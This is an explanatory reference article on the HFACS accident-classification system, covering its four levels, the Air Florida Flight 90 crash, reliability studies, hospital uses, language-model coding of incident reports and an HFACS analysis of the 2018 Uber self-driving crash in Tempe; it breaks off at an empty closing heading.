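# HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, and its use on AI incidents

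## What is HFACS, and how does it sort the causes of an accident?

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, is a list of human and organizational causes of accidents, arranged in four levels. An investigator begins with the last thing a pilot or other operator did before the accident, then works back through that person's condition, the supervision they worked under and the decisions of senior management, choosing causes from the list at each level. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed HFACS from naval aviation accidents in the 1990s and published it in full in 2000. Hospitals have since adopted it. Researchers have also applied it to a fatal self-driving car crash and drawn on it to study incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through tools such as a browser or an account.

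Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) note in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* that human error contributes to 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, though not necessarily as the only cause. They argue that this figure explains little, and compare blaming a crash on pilot error to telling patients they are sick without giving a diagnosis. Accident databases were little help because few had been designed around a theory of error. Most studies, as Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006) later pointed out in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, looked at the weather, the light, or the pilot's age and flight hours, which pilots can do very little about. Safety officers therefore could not aim a remedy at a particular kind of error or check afterwards whether it had worked.

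### The Swiss cheese model

Shappell and Wiegmann based HFACS on the psychologist James Reason's 1990 account of human error, which was originally about the operators of a nuclear power plant. Reason pictured an organization's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

The holes nearest the accident are active failures, which are acts or omissions by the people at the controls that have an immediate effect. The holes further back are latent failures, which are weaknesses in working conditions, supervision or the organization that can go unnoticed for weeks or longer until they contribute to an accident. In an example from Shappell and Wiegmann, management cuts the budget, which reduces training and flying hours. A supervisor then has only out-of-practice pilots to send on a difficult flight. The pilots coordinate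 badly, and one of them makes the error that appears in the accident report. An investigator who looks only at that error will recommend something for that pilot and leave the earlier failures in place for the next pilot.

Shappell and Wiegmann thought the model had changed how people saw accidents but was close to useless in the field, because Reason had never defined the holes, which left investigators without a list of things to look for. To write that list, they went through more than 300 naval aviation accidents from the US Naval Safety Center. They called the result the Taxonomy of Unsafe Operations, then refined it with data from the Army and Air Force safety centers, the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. They drew the categories from the accidents but took the four levels from Reason, so this exercise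 did not test whether four is the right number or whether causes at one level actually lead to those at the level below.

### Unsafe acts: errors and violations

The lowest level holds the active failures, which Shappell and Wiegmann divide into errors and violations. A person commits an error when they work within the rules but fail to achieve what they intended, and a violation when they willfully disregard the rules.

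Errors come in three types. A skill-based error is a slip in something so practiced that it takes little conscious thought. It can be a failure of attention, as when a crew is so absorbed in a burned-out warning light that nobody notices the aircraft descending, or a failure of memory, as when a pilot forgets to lower the landing gear. Shappell and Wiegmann also count poor technique, such as rough handling of the controls, as a skill-based error.

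In a decision error, someone carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. A pilot may misdiagnose an emergency and apply the wrong procedure, or choose badly among several options, for example by flying into a line of thunderstorms because they are keen to get home. Sometimes no procedure exists, and the crew has to invent a solution with very little time to think.

A perceptual error is a wrong response to poor or misleading sensory information. At night, over dark and featureless ground, an aircraft seems higher than it is, and pilots who trust their eyes over their instruments have flown working aircraft into the terrain. HFACS classifies only the pilot's response as an unsafe act. It places the illusion one level up, among the pilot's physiological conditions. Shappell and colleagues call the three types of error "doing", "thinking" and "perceiving" errors for short.

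Suppose an aircraft descends too low on approach. The error is skill-based if the pilot stopped watching the altimeter, a decision error if the pilot judged the lower altitude to be safe, and perceptual if the runway lights created a false impression of height. The flight path could be identical in all three cases, so the category depends on the pilot's attention, judgment or perception. After a fatal crash, an investigator has to infer these from recordings and wreckage.

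Violations are either routine or exceptional. A routine violation is habitual and tolerated by the people in authority. Shappell and Wiegmann's example is a driver who always does 64 mph in a 55 mph zone, where the police rarely ticket anyone going less than 10 mph over the limit. The aviation equivalent is a pilot who regularly flies in marginal weather when authorized only for clear conditions. An exceptional violation is an isolated departure from the rules, such as driving at 105 mph in the same zone or flying under a bridge. These acts count as exceptional because they are neither typical of the person nor condoned by management, not because they are extreme.

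A routine violation is a habitual breach of a rule that is tolerated by the people responsible for enforcing it. The investigator therefore has to look at the next level up to find out who is not enforcing the rule. Disciplining only the pilot who crashed would leave everyone else's habit unchanged. The investigator also can't code a violation from the act alone, and needs to know what the pilot usually did, what colleagues did, and whether supervisors knew.

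### Preconditions

The second level covers the state of the operator, the team or the surroundings that made the unsafe act more likely. Three categories concern the operator's condition:

- Adverse mental states include fatigue, distraction, overconfidence and complacency. A tired pilot misreads a situation that a rested one would have caught.
- Adverse physiological states include illness, lack of oxygen and spatial disorientation. Shappell and Wiegmann dwell on the common cold, which pilots treat with antihistamines and otherwise ignore, though the inner-ear infection that comes with it makes disorientation in cloud more likely.
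- Physical or mental limitations apply when the task asks for more than the person can give. Nobody sees power lines well at night, and some pilots cannot reach every control.

Two more preconditions concern people's own conduct. Crew resource mismanagement means poor communication or coordination, within the cockpit or with controllers and ground staff. An example is the airliner that crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972 while the crew worked on a faulty indicator light and nobody monitored the altitude. Much the same scene illustrates skill-based error, because the missed descent is the unsafe act and the failure to assign someone to fly the aircraft is the precondition. Personal readiness covers turning up unfit for duty, whether from breaking the rules on rest and alcohol or from something no rule forbids, such as running ten miles before a flight. Even when a rule was broken, Shappell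 and Wiegmann do not count this as a violation at the lowest level, since it usually happens away from the cockpit and has no immediate effect.

In 2000 this level had no other categories, and the whole system had 17: five kinds of unsafe act, five preconditions, four kinds of unsafe supervision and three organizational influences. By 2005, when Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues published *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents*, it had 19. The two new categories, the physical environment and the technological environment, are both preconditions. The physical environment covers weather, terrain, heat, vibration and lighting. The technological environment covers the design of equipment and controls, displays, checklists and automation. Early cockpits, for instance, had similar levers for the flaps and the landing gear, and pilots kept raising the gear while still on the ground. Shappell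 and colleagues also describe pilots who follow automation against common sense because it works so well, and pilots who switch it off because it is so unreliable, even when they would be safer using it.

The change from 17 to 19 categories matters because it lets investigators record a problem with the machine itself, such as a confusing display, though still only as something that affects a human operator. With 17 categories, they could record such a problem only indirectly, for example as a bad purchase by management.

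### Supervision and the organization

Unsafe supervision, the third level, has four categories. Inadequate supervision is a failure to provide training, guidance or oversight, as when a pilot is never given the chance to train in crew coordination. Planned inappropriate operations are schedules and crew assignments that put people at unacceptable risk, such as sending two inexperienced pilots into known bad weather at night. Failure to correct a known problem can come to light after a fatal crash, when colleagues tell the investigator that they always knew it would happen to that pilot some day. A supervisory violation is a supervisor's willful breach of the rules, such as letting someone fly without a current license.

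The last two categories, known problems and supervisory violations, are hard to tell apart, for example when a supervisor lets a routine violation continue. Shappell and Wiegmann list failure to discipline unsafe behavior under known problems, but add that failing to enforce existing rules is arguably a supervisory violation. Shappell and colleagues try to settle the question by whether the supervisor broke a specific rule, but two careful people could still classify the same supervisor differently.

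Organizational influences form the top level:

- Resource management concerns people, money and equipment. In lean years companies tend to cut training early.
- Organizational climate covers the chain of command, official policy and unofficial culture. Some managers praise the safety policy in public and ignore it behind closed doors.
- Operational process means the rules and pace of everyday work, including schedules, incentives, procedures and audits. If management raises the tempo beyond what the staff can cover, supervisors start to skimp on crew rest.

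The list stops at the edge of the organization, though some later users have added a level above it.

### The Defense Department's version

The US military services have repeatedly rewritten HFACS for their own use. Version 8.0, dated May 2022, is attached to the Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*, an agreement among the safety offices of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Coast Guard. This version keeps the four levels but is much more detailed, with 101 codes in 18 groups.

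The services now call violations "known deviations" and apply the code only if the person did not intend the bad outcome. They divide these deviations into well-meant workarounds, widespread habits, and plain indiscipline. Perceptual errors are no longer a separate group. A misjudged altitude now counts as an error of judgment, a misread instrument as a skill-based error, and spatial disorientation as a physiological condition. The services also added training, both as a precondition (the person was untrained or out of practice) and as an organizational failing (the course was poor). An investigator who blames an automated system or a badly designed control must also code the organizational causes, which in practice means asking who bought the equipment or wrote the policy.

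These changes make it risky to compare figures across versions. A drop in perceptual errors from an old data set to a new one could come entirely from the new classification rules.

### One crash through the four levels

On January 13, 1982, Air Florida Flight 90, a Boeing 737, took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm, hit the 14th Street Bridge and sank in the Potomac River. Seventy-eight people died, four of them in vehicles on the bridge. According to the NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982), ground staff finished deicing the aircraft at 3:10 pm, and it then stood in falling snow for about 49 minutes before the tower cleared it for takeoff. When the first officer read out the anti-ice item on the checklist, the captain answered "off". Both pilots talked about the ice they could see on the wings.

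The first officer was flying. As the aircraft gathered speed, he said, "that don't seem right, does it?", then said twice more that something was wrong. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty", meaning 80 knots. The first officer wavered ("maybe it is", then "I don't know"). About half a minute after his first remark, the aircraft reached the speed at which the crew could no longer count on stopping. The gauges showed full takeoff thrust while the engines produced much less. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a later account of the crash, gives the likely explanation that ice had blocked the pressure probes at the engine inlets.

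HFACS did not exist in 1982, and Shappell and Wiegmann used the crash to illustrate only one point. A fuller coding of the crash might look like this.

| Level | What happened | Possible category | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Captain did not abandon the takeoff | Decision error | NTSB, probable cause |
| Unsafe act | Engine anti-ice stayed off | Skill-based error if habit, decision error if choice | NTSB, probable cause |
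| Unsafe act | Crew took off with snow or ice on the wings | Decision error, or a violation | NTSB, probable cause; FAA on the rule requiring a clean aircraft |
| Precondition | Captain dismissed the first officer's doubts | Crew resource mismanagement | Cockpit recording |
| Precondition | Gauges overstated thrust | Technological environment | FAA |
| Precondition | Heavy snow during the wait | Physical environment | NTSB, contributing factor |
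| Supervision | Airline paired these two pilots | Planned inappropriate operations | Shappell and Wiegmann, suggestion only |
| Organization | Pressure to recover the schedule after the airport closed | Operational process | FAA, as a general condition that day |

There is less evidence for the rows toward the bottom of the table. The NTSB's probable cause is about the flight crew, and its contributing factors are the long delay, the 737's tendency to pitch up with ice on its wings and the crew's limited experience of winter flying. The NTSB doesn't mention a supervisor or manager in any of these findings.

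Shappell and Wiegmann added crew pairing themselves. They write that dictatorial senior captains and weak junior co-pilots communicate badly, that such conditions "likely contributed" here, and that the captain repeatedly rebuffed the first officer. They then acknowledge that the NTSB had not specifically addressed pairing, and weaken their claim to "perhaps". The NTSB's material does not fit the stereotype very well. Colleagues described the captain as a quiet man who led much as other captains did, and the first officer as someone who would not hesitate to speak up. The first officer did speak up, and in the NTSB's narrative of the takeoff run, the captain is quoted flatly contradicting him only once.

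Inexperience would be a stronger argument for a pairing problem. The captain had made eight takeoffs or landings in freezing or near-freezing precipitation since his promotion to captain on the 737. The first officer had made two with the airline, and the pair had flown together for only 17½ hours. The captain had also failed a check flight in 1980, partly over his use of checklists, and a proficiency check in 1981, though he passed the retests. This evidence shows only that the pairing was risky. To justify the code, an investigator would need to know who drew up the roster and what that person knew.

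### From the sequence of events to the codes

The military handbook attached to the Naval Safety Command's policy sets out the procedure in four steps. Investigators first reconstruct the sequence of events, identify everything abnormal, and ask why each abnormal event happened, and why that happened in turn. They then work out how the causes relate: which ones acted directly on the person who made the final error, which created the conditions for it, and which only made the injuries or damage worse. They assign codes only in the third step, using a set of guiding questions for each level. Lastly, they write a statement for every code, tying it to the evidence. According to the handbook, if the statement is hard to write, the code probably does not apply or the evidence needs another look.

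It is sensible to identify causes before choosing codes, because investigators are then less likely to go through the list looking for evidence to match. But other advice in the same handbook works against this. Every unsafe act must carry at least one precondition concerning the individual, so the rule partly explains a high count of preconditions in military data. Investigators should also favor codes that support a corrective action, which is useful to a commander but could leave out causes nobody knows how to fix.

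The written statement is probably the strongest of the four checks. The crew-pairing code for Flight 90 would have trouble passing it, because Shappell and Wiegmann had a plausible mechanism but no evidence about how the airline came to pair those two pilots.

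## How well has HFACS worked in aviation and healthcare?

People who code accidents with HFACS agree fairly well on the broad levels and less well on the detailed categories, but they could agree on every code and still learn nothing from the accident. The codes do reveal patterns, though some of these come from the accident reports or the coding rules rather than from the accidents. Even when the codes point to a real problem, it may go unfixed, and there is very little evidence on whether using HFACS leads to fewer accidents.

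### US commercial aviation

*A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) tested HFACS outside the military, using 119 accidents on scheduled US carriers between 1990 and 1996 in which the crew was at least partly at fault. An aviation psychologist and a commercial pilot each assigned the 319 human causes listed by the NTSB to HFACS categories, without adding any causes of their own, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

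| Category | All 119 accidents | Larger airlines (44) | Smaller commuter carriers (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 60.5% | 63.6% | 58.7% |
| Decision error | 28.6% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| Violation | 26.9% | 25.0% | 28.0% |
| Perceptual error | 14.3% | 20.5% | 10.7% |
| Crew resource mismanagement | 29.4% | 40.9% | 22.7% |
| Adverse mental state | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Physical or mental limitation | 10.9% | 2.3% | 16.0% |
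| Any unsafe supervision | 6.7% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Any organizational influence | 10.1% | 20.5% | 4.0% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because most accidents have several causes.

Some of these differences make sense. Crew coordination failed more often at the larger airlines, possibly because some commuter aircraft have only one pilot. Commuter pilots more often faced situations beyond their abilities, and Wiegmann and Shappell note that they tended to be younger and less experienced.

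The most useful finding was that accidents involving poor crew coordination and decision-making stayed roughly level over the seven years, even though the FAA and the airlines had spent heavily on training crews in both. This would have been hard to see in the NTSB's records, where each accident looks more or less unique.

The trend in violations is less convincing. The share of accidents involving violations rose from 6% in 1990 to 46% in 1996, but with an average of 17 accidents a year, 6% is about one accident. Wiegmann and Shappell call the increase appreciable in their results but slight in their discussion.

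They also report that all 319 causes fitted somewhere in HFACS, so the military list needed no new categories for airlines. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a category as broad as "decision error" can cover almost any bad choice, and a cause put in the wrong category still counts as fitting.

Only 16% of the accidents had any cause at the two upper levels, and organizational climate never appeared. Wiegmann and Shappell offer two explanations. Supervisors and managers may matter less in airline accidents than Reason's model implies, in which case HFACS could have fewer categories. Or they may matter a great deal, but investigators rarely look for their influence.

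The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because the coders used only the causes that the NTSB had named. The Air Florida crash is consistent with the second, because the NTSB's findings mentioned no manager, even though the crew's limited winter experience gave some reason to ask about one. The gap between the larger airlines (20.5% with an organizational cause) and the commuter carriers (4.0%) is also ambiguous. Large airlines may have more organizational failings, or investigators may investigate more thoroughly after a large airliner crashes. The 16% figure therefore measures how often the NTSB named a supervisory or organizational cause, and is a poor estimate of how often one was present.

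### Do different people choose the same categories?

Researchers call this inter-rater reliability, and they often measure it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each sort the same 100 causes into 70 errors and 30 violations, and they give the same label to 80 of the causes. Their raw agreement is 80%.

But two people labeling at random in those proportions would both say "error" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "violation" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58% of causes by luck. Kappa measures how far the real coders got from there toward perfect agreement:

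kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The two coders in the airline study had an agreement score of 0.71, which Wiegmann and Shappell describe as good by a standard scale. Coders of military accidents had agreed more, in some cases almost completely. Wiegmann and Shappell suggest this was because the military coders had more detailed, privileged files, or because the HFACS definitions were too closely tied to military flying.

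Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) ran a larger test, reported in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. They asked 125 safety professionals, recruited from two-day HFACS workshops, to classify 95 causes from real incidents, five for each of the 19 categories. They concluded that HFACS is reliable, both between coders and when the same coder repeats the task. Ergai (2013) was more cautious in the doctoral dissertation behind the paper, calling HFACS "reasonably reliable" but reporting that five categories fell below the minimum acceptable level, and recommending a standard training program.

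The test also gave participants each cause ready-made, whereas investigators have to find the causes in an accident file. Two investigators could agree on how to label "pilot failed to monitor altitude" and still disagree on whether to count fatigue or a bad roster as a cause.

Researchers disagree about how reliable HFACS is. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested air traffic controllers and human factors specialists in a small military air traffic control organization and found low consensus. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014 and found that most reported acceptable reliability. In a 2017 letter, Burnham, of the Air Force Safety Center, replied that only three studies had tested HFACS specifically for reliability, and that two of them had found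 it unreliable. According to Burnham, who was giving a personal view, the US Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents (Classes C and D) in October 2015 because the Defense Department's version of HFACS was unreliable.

Both counts could be correct. Cohen and colleagues included any paper that reported a reliability figure, and in many HFACS studies that figure comes from two or three coders who work together and know the system well. Burnham counted only tests designed to measure reliability, and the Air Force's complaint was about a much more detailed version of HFACS. Wiegmann and Shappell, who created HFACS, co-wrote both the favorable review and the 2016 test.

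Agreement seems to drop as the categories get finer. *Causal analysis of radiotherapy safety incidents based on a hybrid model* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test in which radiation oncology staff agreed 85% of the time on the main levels and 73% on the categories within them. These percentages come from only eight incidents and are not corrected for chance agreement. The paper also describes another test, in which novices with about an hour of training matched experts on the main levels but agreed less well on the categories.

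Some of the disagreement is systematic. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* (Chan and Li, 2023) analyzed how 144 pilots at a large international airline classified the causes of accidents. Pilots with at least 10,000 flight hours were more inclined than less experienced pilots to blame the upper levels. If an airline replaced a junior safety team with a senior one, its records could therefore show more organizational failings even if the organization hadn't changed.

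### Medication errors and radiotherapy

In *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan*, Ko, Hsieh and Huang (2023) worked with a regional hospital of more than 400 beds to analyze 37 medication events. Twelve were near misses from the hospital, and the other 25 came from Taiwan's national reporting system and could plausibly have happened at the hospital. Seven nurses and pharmacists, each with more than 12 years' experience, received at least ten hours of HFACS training. They turned each event into a flowchart, picked out the actions that might have caused it, and traced each action up through the four HFACS levels, producing 248 paths.

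The most common categories at the four HFACS levels were decision error (48% of paths), physical or mental limitations (37%), failure to correct a known problem (40%) and organizational process (48%). A hospital could use these findings, which suggest, for instance, that supervisors often knew about a problem before it harmed or nearly harmed a patient.

However, the counts at each level in Ko and colleagues' study add up to 248, so every path contains one unsafe act, one precondition, one supervisory failure and one organizational failure. The method required the staff to find a cause at every level. Upper-level causes appear in 16% of Wiegmann and Shappell's accidents and in 100% of Ko and colleagues' paths, but neither number measures how often managers contribute to accidents. The hospital can learn only from comparisons within a level, such as organizational process against resource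 management.

Ko and colleagues also built statistical models to predict one level from the others, which they suggest hospitals could use to anticipate errors. Their model for perceptual errors was correct for 90.7% of paths. But only 9.3% of paths contain a perceptual error, so always guessing "no perceptual error" would also be right 90.7% of the time. The model for skill-based errors was only slightly better than always guessing no (80.6% against 80.2%). Some of the models were better at ranking paths from more to less likely, but 248 paths from 37 events is little data for seven models. Ko and colleagues caution that the results apply only to the one hospital.

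He and colleagues studied 81 radiotherapy incidents from a US national reporting system. Two physicists coded the incidents together and consulted colleagues when they disagreed, so the study doesn't measure how closely independent coders would have agreed. They found 321 contributing factors, of which 29% were unsafe acts, 33% preconditions, 24% supervisory failures and 13% organizational influences. The most common problem was wrong data transfer or settings during treatment planning, which occurred in 17 of the 81 incidents.

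They then fed the codes into a Bayesian network, which models how the presence of one cause changes the probability of others. In this network, organizational influences affect supervision, which affects preconditions, which affect unsafe acts. He and colleagues measured each link as the proportional increase in the lower factor's probability when the higher factor is present rather than absent. The largest increase for unsafe acts was 1.70, for the effect of the operator's condition on skill-based errors. This means these errors were 2.7 times as likely when the operator was tired, distracted or short of time.

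This result is plausible and useful, since it points toward workload. The results for the upper levels are shakier. He and colleagues emphasize organizational climate partly because their figure for its effect on inadequate supervision is 3.87, which would make inadequate supervision almost five times as likely when the climate is poor. But their network also puts the overall probability of a poor climate at 25.3% and of inadequate supervision at 57.6%, which is incompatible with that figure. Even if a poor climate always led to inadequate supervision, the probability of inadequate supervision in incidents without a poor climate would have to be about 43% to give 57.6% overall. Going from 43% to 100% is a relative increase of 1.3, so 3.87 is impossible. The figure linking climate to poor teamwork fails the same check.

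The network can't confirm the HFACS hierarchy either, because He and colleagues assumed it when they drew the links. Their results are weak evidence against it, since supervisory failures had almost no effect on the operator's condition or on teamwork, although Reason's model implies they should.

### Can AI do the coding?

Reading and coding hundreds of reports takes a long time. In *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a shift toward language models and other automated methods. They also warn that factors can overlap between the individual, supervisory and organizational levels, which makes coding less consistent. A model trained on human codes would learn the same inconsistencies.

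*Artificial Intelligence-Based Incident Learning System* describes AI-ILS, which Jinia, Chapman and colleagues built at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Doctors, physicists, nurses and other staff wrote 1,548 mock radiotherapy incidents. The team used 1,241 to train Llama 3.1, an open language model, and kept the other 307 for testing. Training raised accuracy on the test incidents from 53% to 80%.

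The team then ran the trained model on 350 real incidents, and two experts reviewed its classifications. They agreed with 79% and were unsure about another 10% because the reports contained too little information. The model took 31 minutes, while human review took more than ten hours.

In the journal version, Jinia and co-authors report 79% accuracy and 88% agreement with experts on 350 real incidents. The 88% may exclude the uncertain cases, since 79 out of 90 is 88%. Neither figure is comparable with agreement between two independent coders, because the experts saw the model's answer first, and people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion that they might not have come up with themselves.

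Researchers have also tested seven general-purpose language models on 200 drone incident reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's codes that were right with the share of the right codes it found. The maximum score is 1. Averaged over 18 categories, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.76. On ten categories of unsafe acts and preconditions, human experts averaged 0.73 and the best of three models averaged 0.67, though that model was better than the experts at identifying decision errors. The comparison is not quite neutral, because the experts produced the answer key by checking the output of another model from the same company.

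All the models did worse at the higher levels of the hierarchy. GPT-4o made more than twice as many omissions as false detections, and over a third of the omissions were organizational causes. Wiegmann and Shappell found the same weakness in the NTSB's records. A pilot's report describes what the pilot did and may not mention budgets or training policy. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes with the information they have, but they can't recover information missing from the reports. A model is most useful for sorting a large backlog of reports and flagging those that need a human investigator to follow up by phone.

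### From causes to fewer accidents

HFACS helps investigators identify causes but doesn't give them remedies. A companion tool, the Human Factors Intervention Matrix (HFIX), helps them find remedies. As Chan and Li explain, a safety team considers five kinds of remedy for each HFACS category: changes to the organization, the people, the technology, the task and the physical environment. The team then judges each proposal on cost, acceptability, feasibility, effectiveness and sustainability.

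If a crew failed to notice the aircraft descending while they dealt with a warning light, the obvious remedy would be more training. HFIX would also prompt the team to consider a clearer altitude alert, a rule that one pilot always flies while the other troubleshoots, better cockpit lighting, and a change in how the airline audits its crews. This should produce a wider range of ideas, but the effectiveness score is the team's own forecast, so someone still has to check afterwards whether the remedy worked.

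Wiegmann and Shappell report one success, writing that the Navy and Marine Corps reduced accidents involving violations by enforcing the rules and holding both aircrew and supervisors accountable. Their 2001 study gives no figures and cites as evidence a 1999 abstract they wrote with four colleagues. Even if the reduction was real, its direct cause was stricter enforcement. HFACS deserves credit only if it led commanders to a policy they would not otherwise have chosen, and if violations were not already falling for another reason.

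The airline data don't show whether acting on HFACS findings reduces accidents. Skill-based errors were at their lowest in 1995 and 1996, but Wiegmann and Shappell decline to credit any particular program, because the industry had not applied its changes systematically or aimed them at specific types of error. Better training, better pilot selection or the move from turboprops to jets could each explain the drop. The two healthcare studies examined past events, and neither team measured whether incidents fell after a hospital acted on the findings.

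## What does HFACS reveal about a self-driving car crash?

In the aviation and hospital studies, a person was doing the work when it went wrong. But when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, software was driving and a person was supposed to be watching it. HFACS works fairly well for classifying the failures of that person and her employer, but less well for those of the software, because it puts a perception failure and an engineering decision in the same category. It also has no category for the state government that allowed the tests.

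### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

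| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changed to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changed to "other" and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
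| 1.2 | Changed to "bicycle", recognized an emergency and began a one-second hold on braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ended the hold, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer away |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

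Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the hold, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the system never braked hard, even though that would have reduced the force of the impact.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

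The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

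The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

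### An HFACS coding from before the final report

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) applied eight accident analysis methods to the crash, eight months before the NTSB published its findings. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, had commissioned Stanton to recommend a method for investigating road crashes. He worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage. Using HFACS, he identified 12 failures.

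| Level | Category | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Operational process | Uber did not identify risky behavior in the testing program |
| Supervision | Inadequate supervision | Driver had too many tasks |
| Supervision | Failure to correct a known problem | Test plans did not identify risky behavior by drivers |
| Precondition | Physical environment | Paved area looked like a crossing |
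| Precondition | Physical environment | Sign against crossing was unlit |
| Precondition | Technological environment | Uber disabled Volvo's safety system |
| Precondition | Technological environment | Software misclassified Herzberg |
| Precondition | Adverse physiological state | Herzberg was intoxicated |
| Precondition | Physical or mental limitation | Driver's tasks conflicted |
| Unsafe act | Decision error | Herzberg did not use the crosswalk |
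| Unsafe act | Perceptual error | Driver lost awareness of the road |
| Unsafe act | Routine violation | Driver allegedly watched a show on her phone |

The misclassification and the disabled Volvo brakes both fall under technological environment, but they need different remedies. The software couldn't do something Uber needed it to do, so the remedy is better software. The Volvo brakes worked, and engineers chose to turn them off. To prevent that, a company needs someone with the authority to stop engineers from removing a safeguard without replacing it. Stanton's commentary mentions the disabled safety system as an example of the risky behavior that Uber's management missed, but someone counting codes across many crashes would see only two equipment problems.

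The table also puts Herzberg and the Uber operator in the same hierarchy. HFACS assumes that failures higher up create the conditions for those lower down, but Uber did not employ or supervise Herzberg, and its management had no influence over where she crossed.

Two of the other codes are doubtful. Stanton codes a risk that Uber had failed to identify as a failure to correct a known problem, but that category requires someone to have known about the problem. He also codes the operator's loss of awareness as a perceptual error, although she had a clear view of the road and was looking elsewhere. Under Shappell and Wiegmann's definitions, that would be a skill-based error of attention or part of the phone violation.

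### Coding the NTSB's final findings

The NTSB did not use HFACS. The coding in this table is original to this reference.

| Level | NTSB finding | Suggested category |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Operator looked at her phone instead of the road, against company policy | Violation |
| Precondition | Automation complacency | Adverse mental state |
| Precondition | Software could not identify Herzberg or predict her path | Technological environment |
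| Precondition | Uber's system withheld hard braking, and Volvo's system was off | Technological environment |
| Supervision | Supervisors rarely checked the in-car video | Inadequate supervision |
| Supervision | Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one | Planned inappropriate operations |
| Organization | Uber did not adequately manage the risks of its software's limitations | Operational process |
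| Organization | Inadequate safety culture | Organizational climate |
| None | Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired | No clear place |
| None | Arizona's oversight was insufficient | No place |

Upper-level causes are much more prominent here than in Wiegmann and Shappell's airline study. In Tempe, the NTSB examined Uber's training, staffing, camera checks and safety policies. It found that the division running the tests had no safety department or formal safety plan, and that the head of operations was also the safety manager, with no experience in safety management. This is only one crash, but it fits the explanation that investigators find upper-level causes when they look for them.

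The final evidence also changes some of Stanton's codes. His "too many tasks" code included making notes on a tablet, but the operator hadn't touched the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash. The stronger criticism is that Uber had removed the second operator about five months earlier, which let it run more test cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or made the operator less willing to watch a show.

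There is also better evidence now that Uber's managers knew operators were breaking its phone policy. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators doing so, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers took violations seriously when they found them, but they rarely looked, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. It is therefore unclear whether her violation was routine in the HFACS sense, because supervisors may not have known about the habit.

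Stanton also thought that the software tried to use the Volvo's emergency brakes and couldn't because engineers had disabled them. The NTSB found that Uber's system could brake the car itself but was designed to withhold hard braking. Engineers had therefore made two separate decisions that reduced the car's ability to stop, one to disable Volvo's emergency brakes and one to limit Uber's own braking. HFACS puts both under technological environment.

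Arizona's role does not fit any HFACS category. The state required no application or permit from companies testing with an operator in the car. An investigator could record the effect of this policy under Uber's operational process, since Uber chose to test with few safeguards. But that code would lead only to a remedy for Uber, whereas the NTSB addressed two of its six recommendations to the state.

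### What AcciMap and STAMP add

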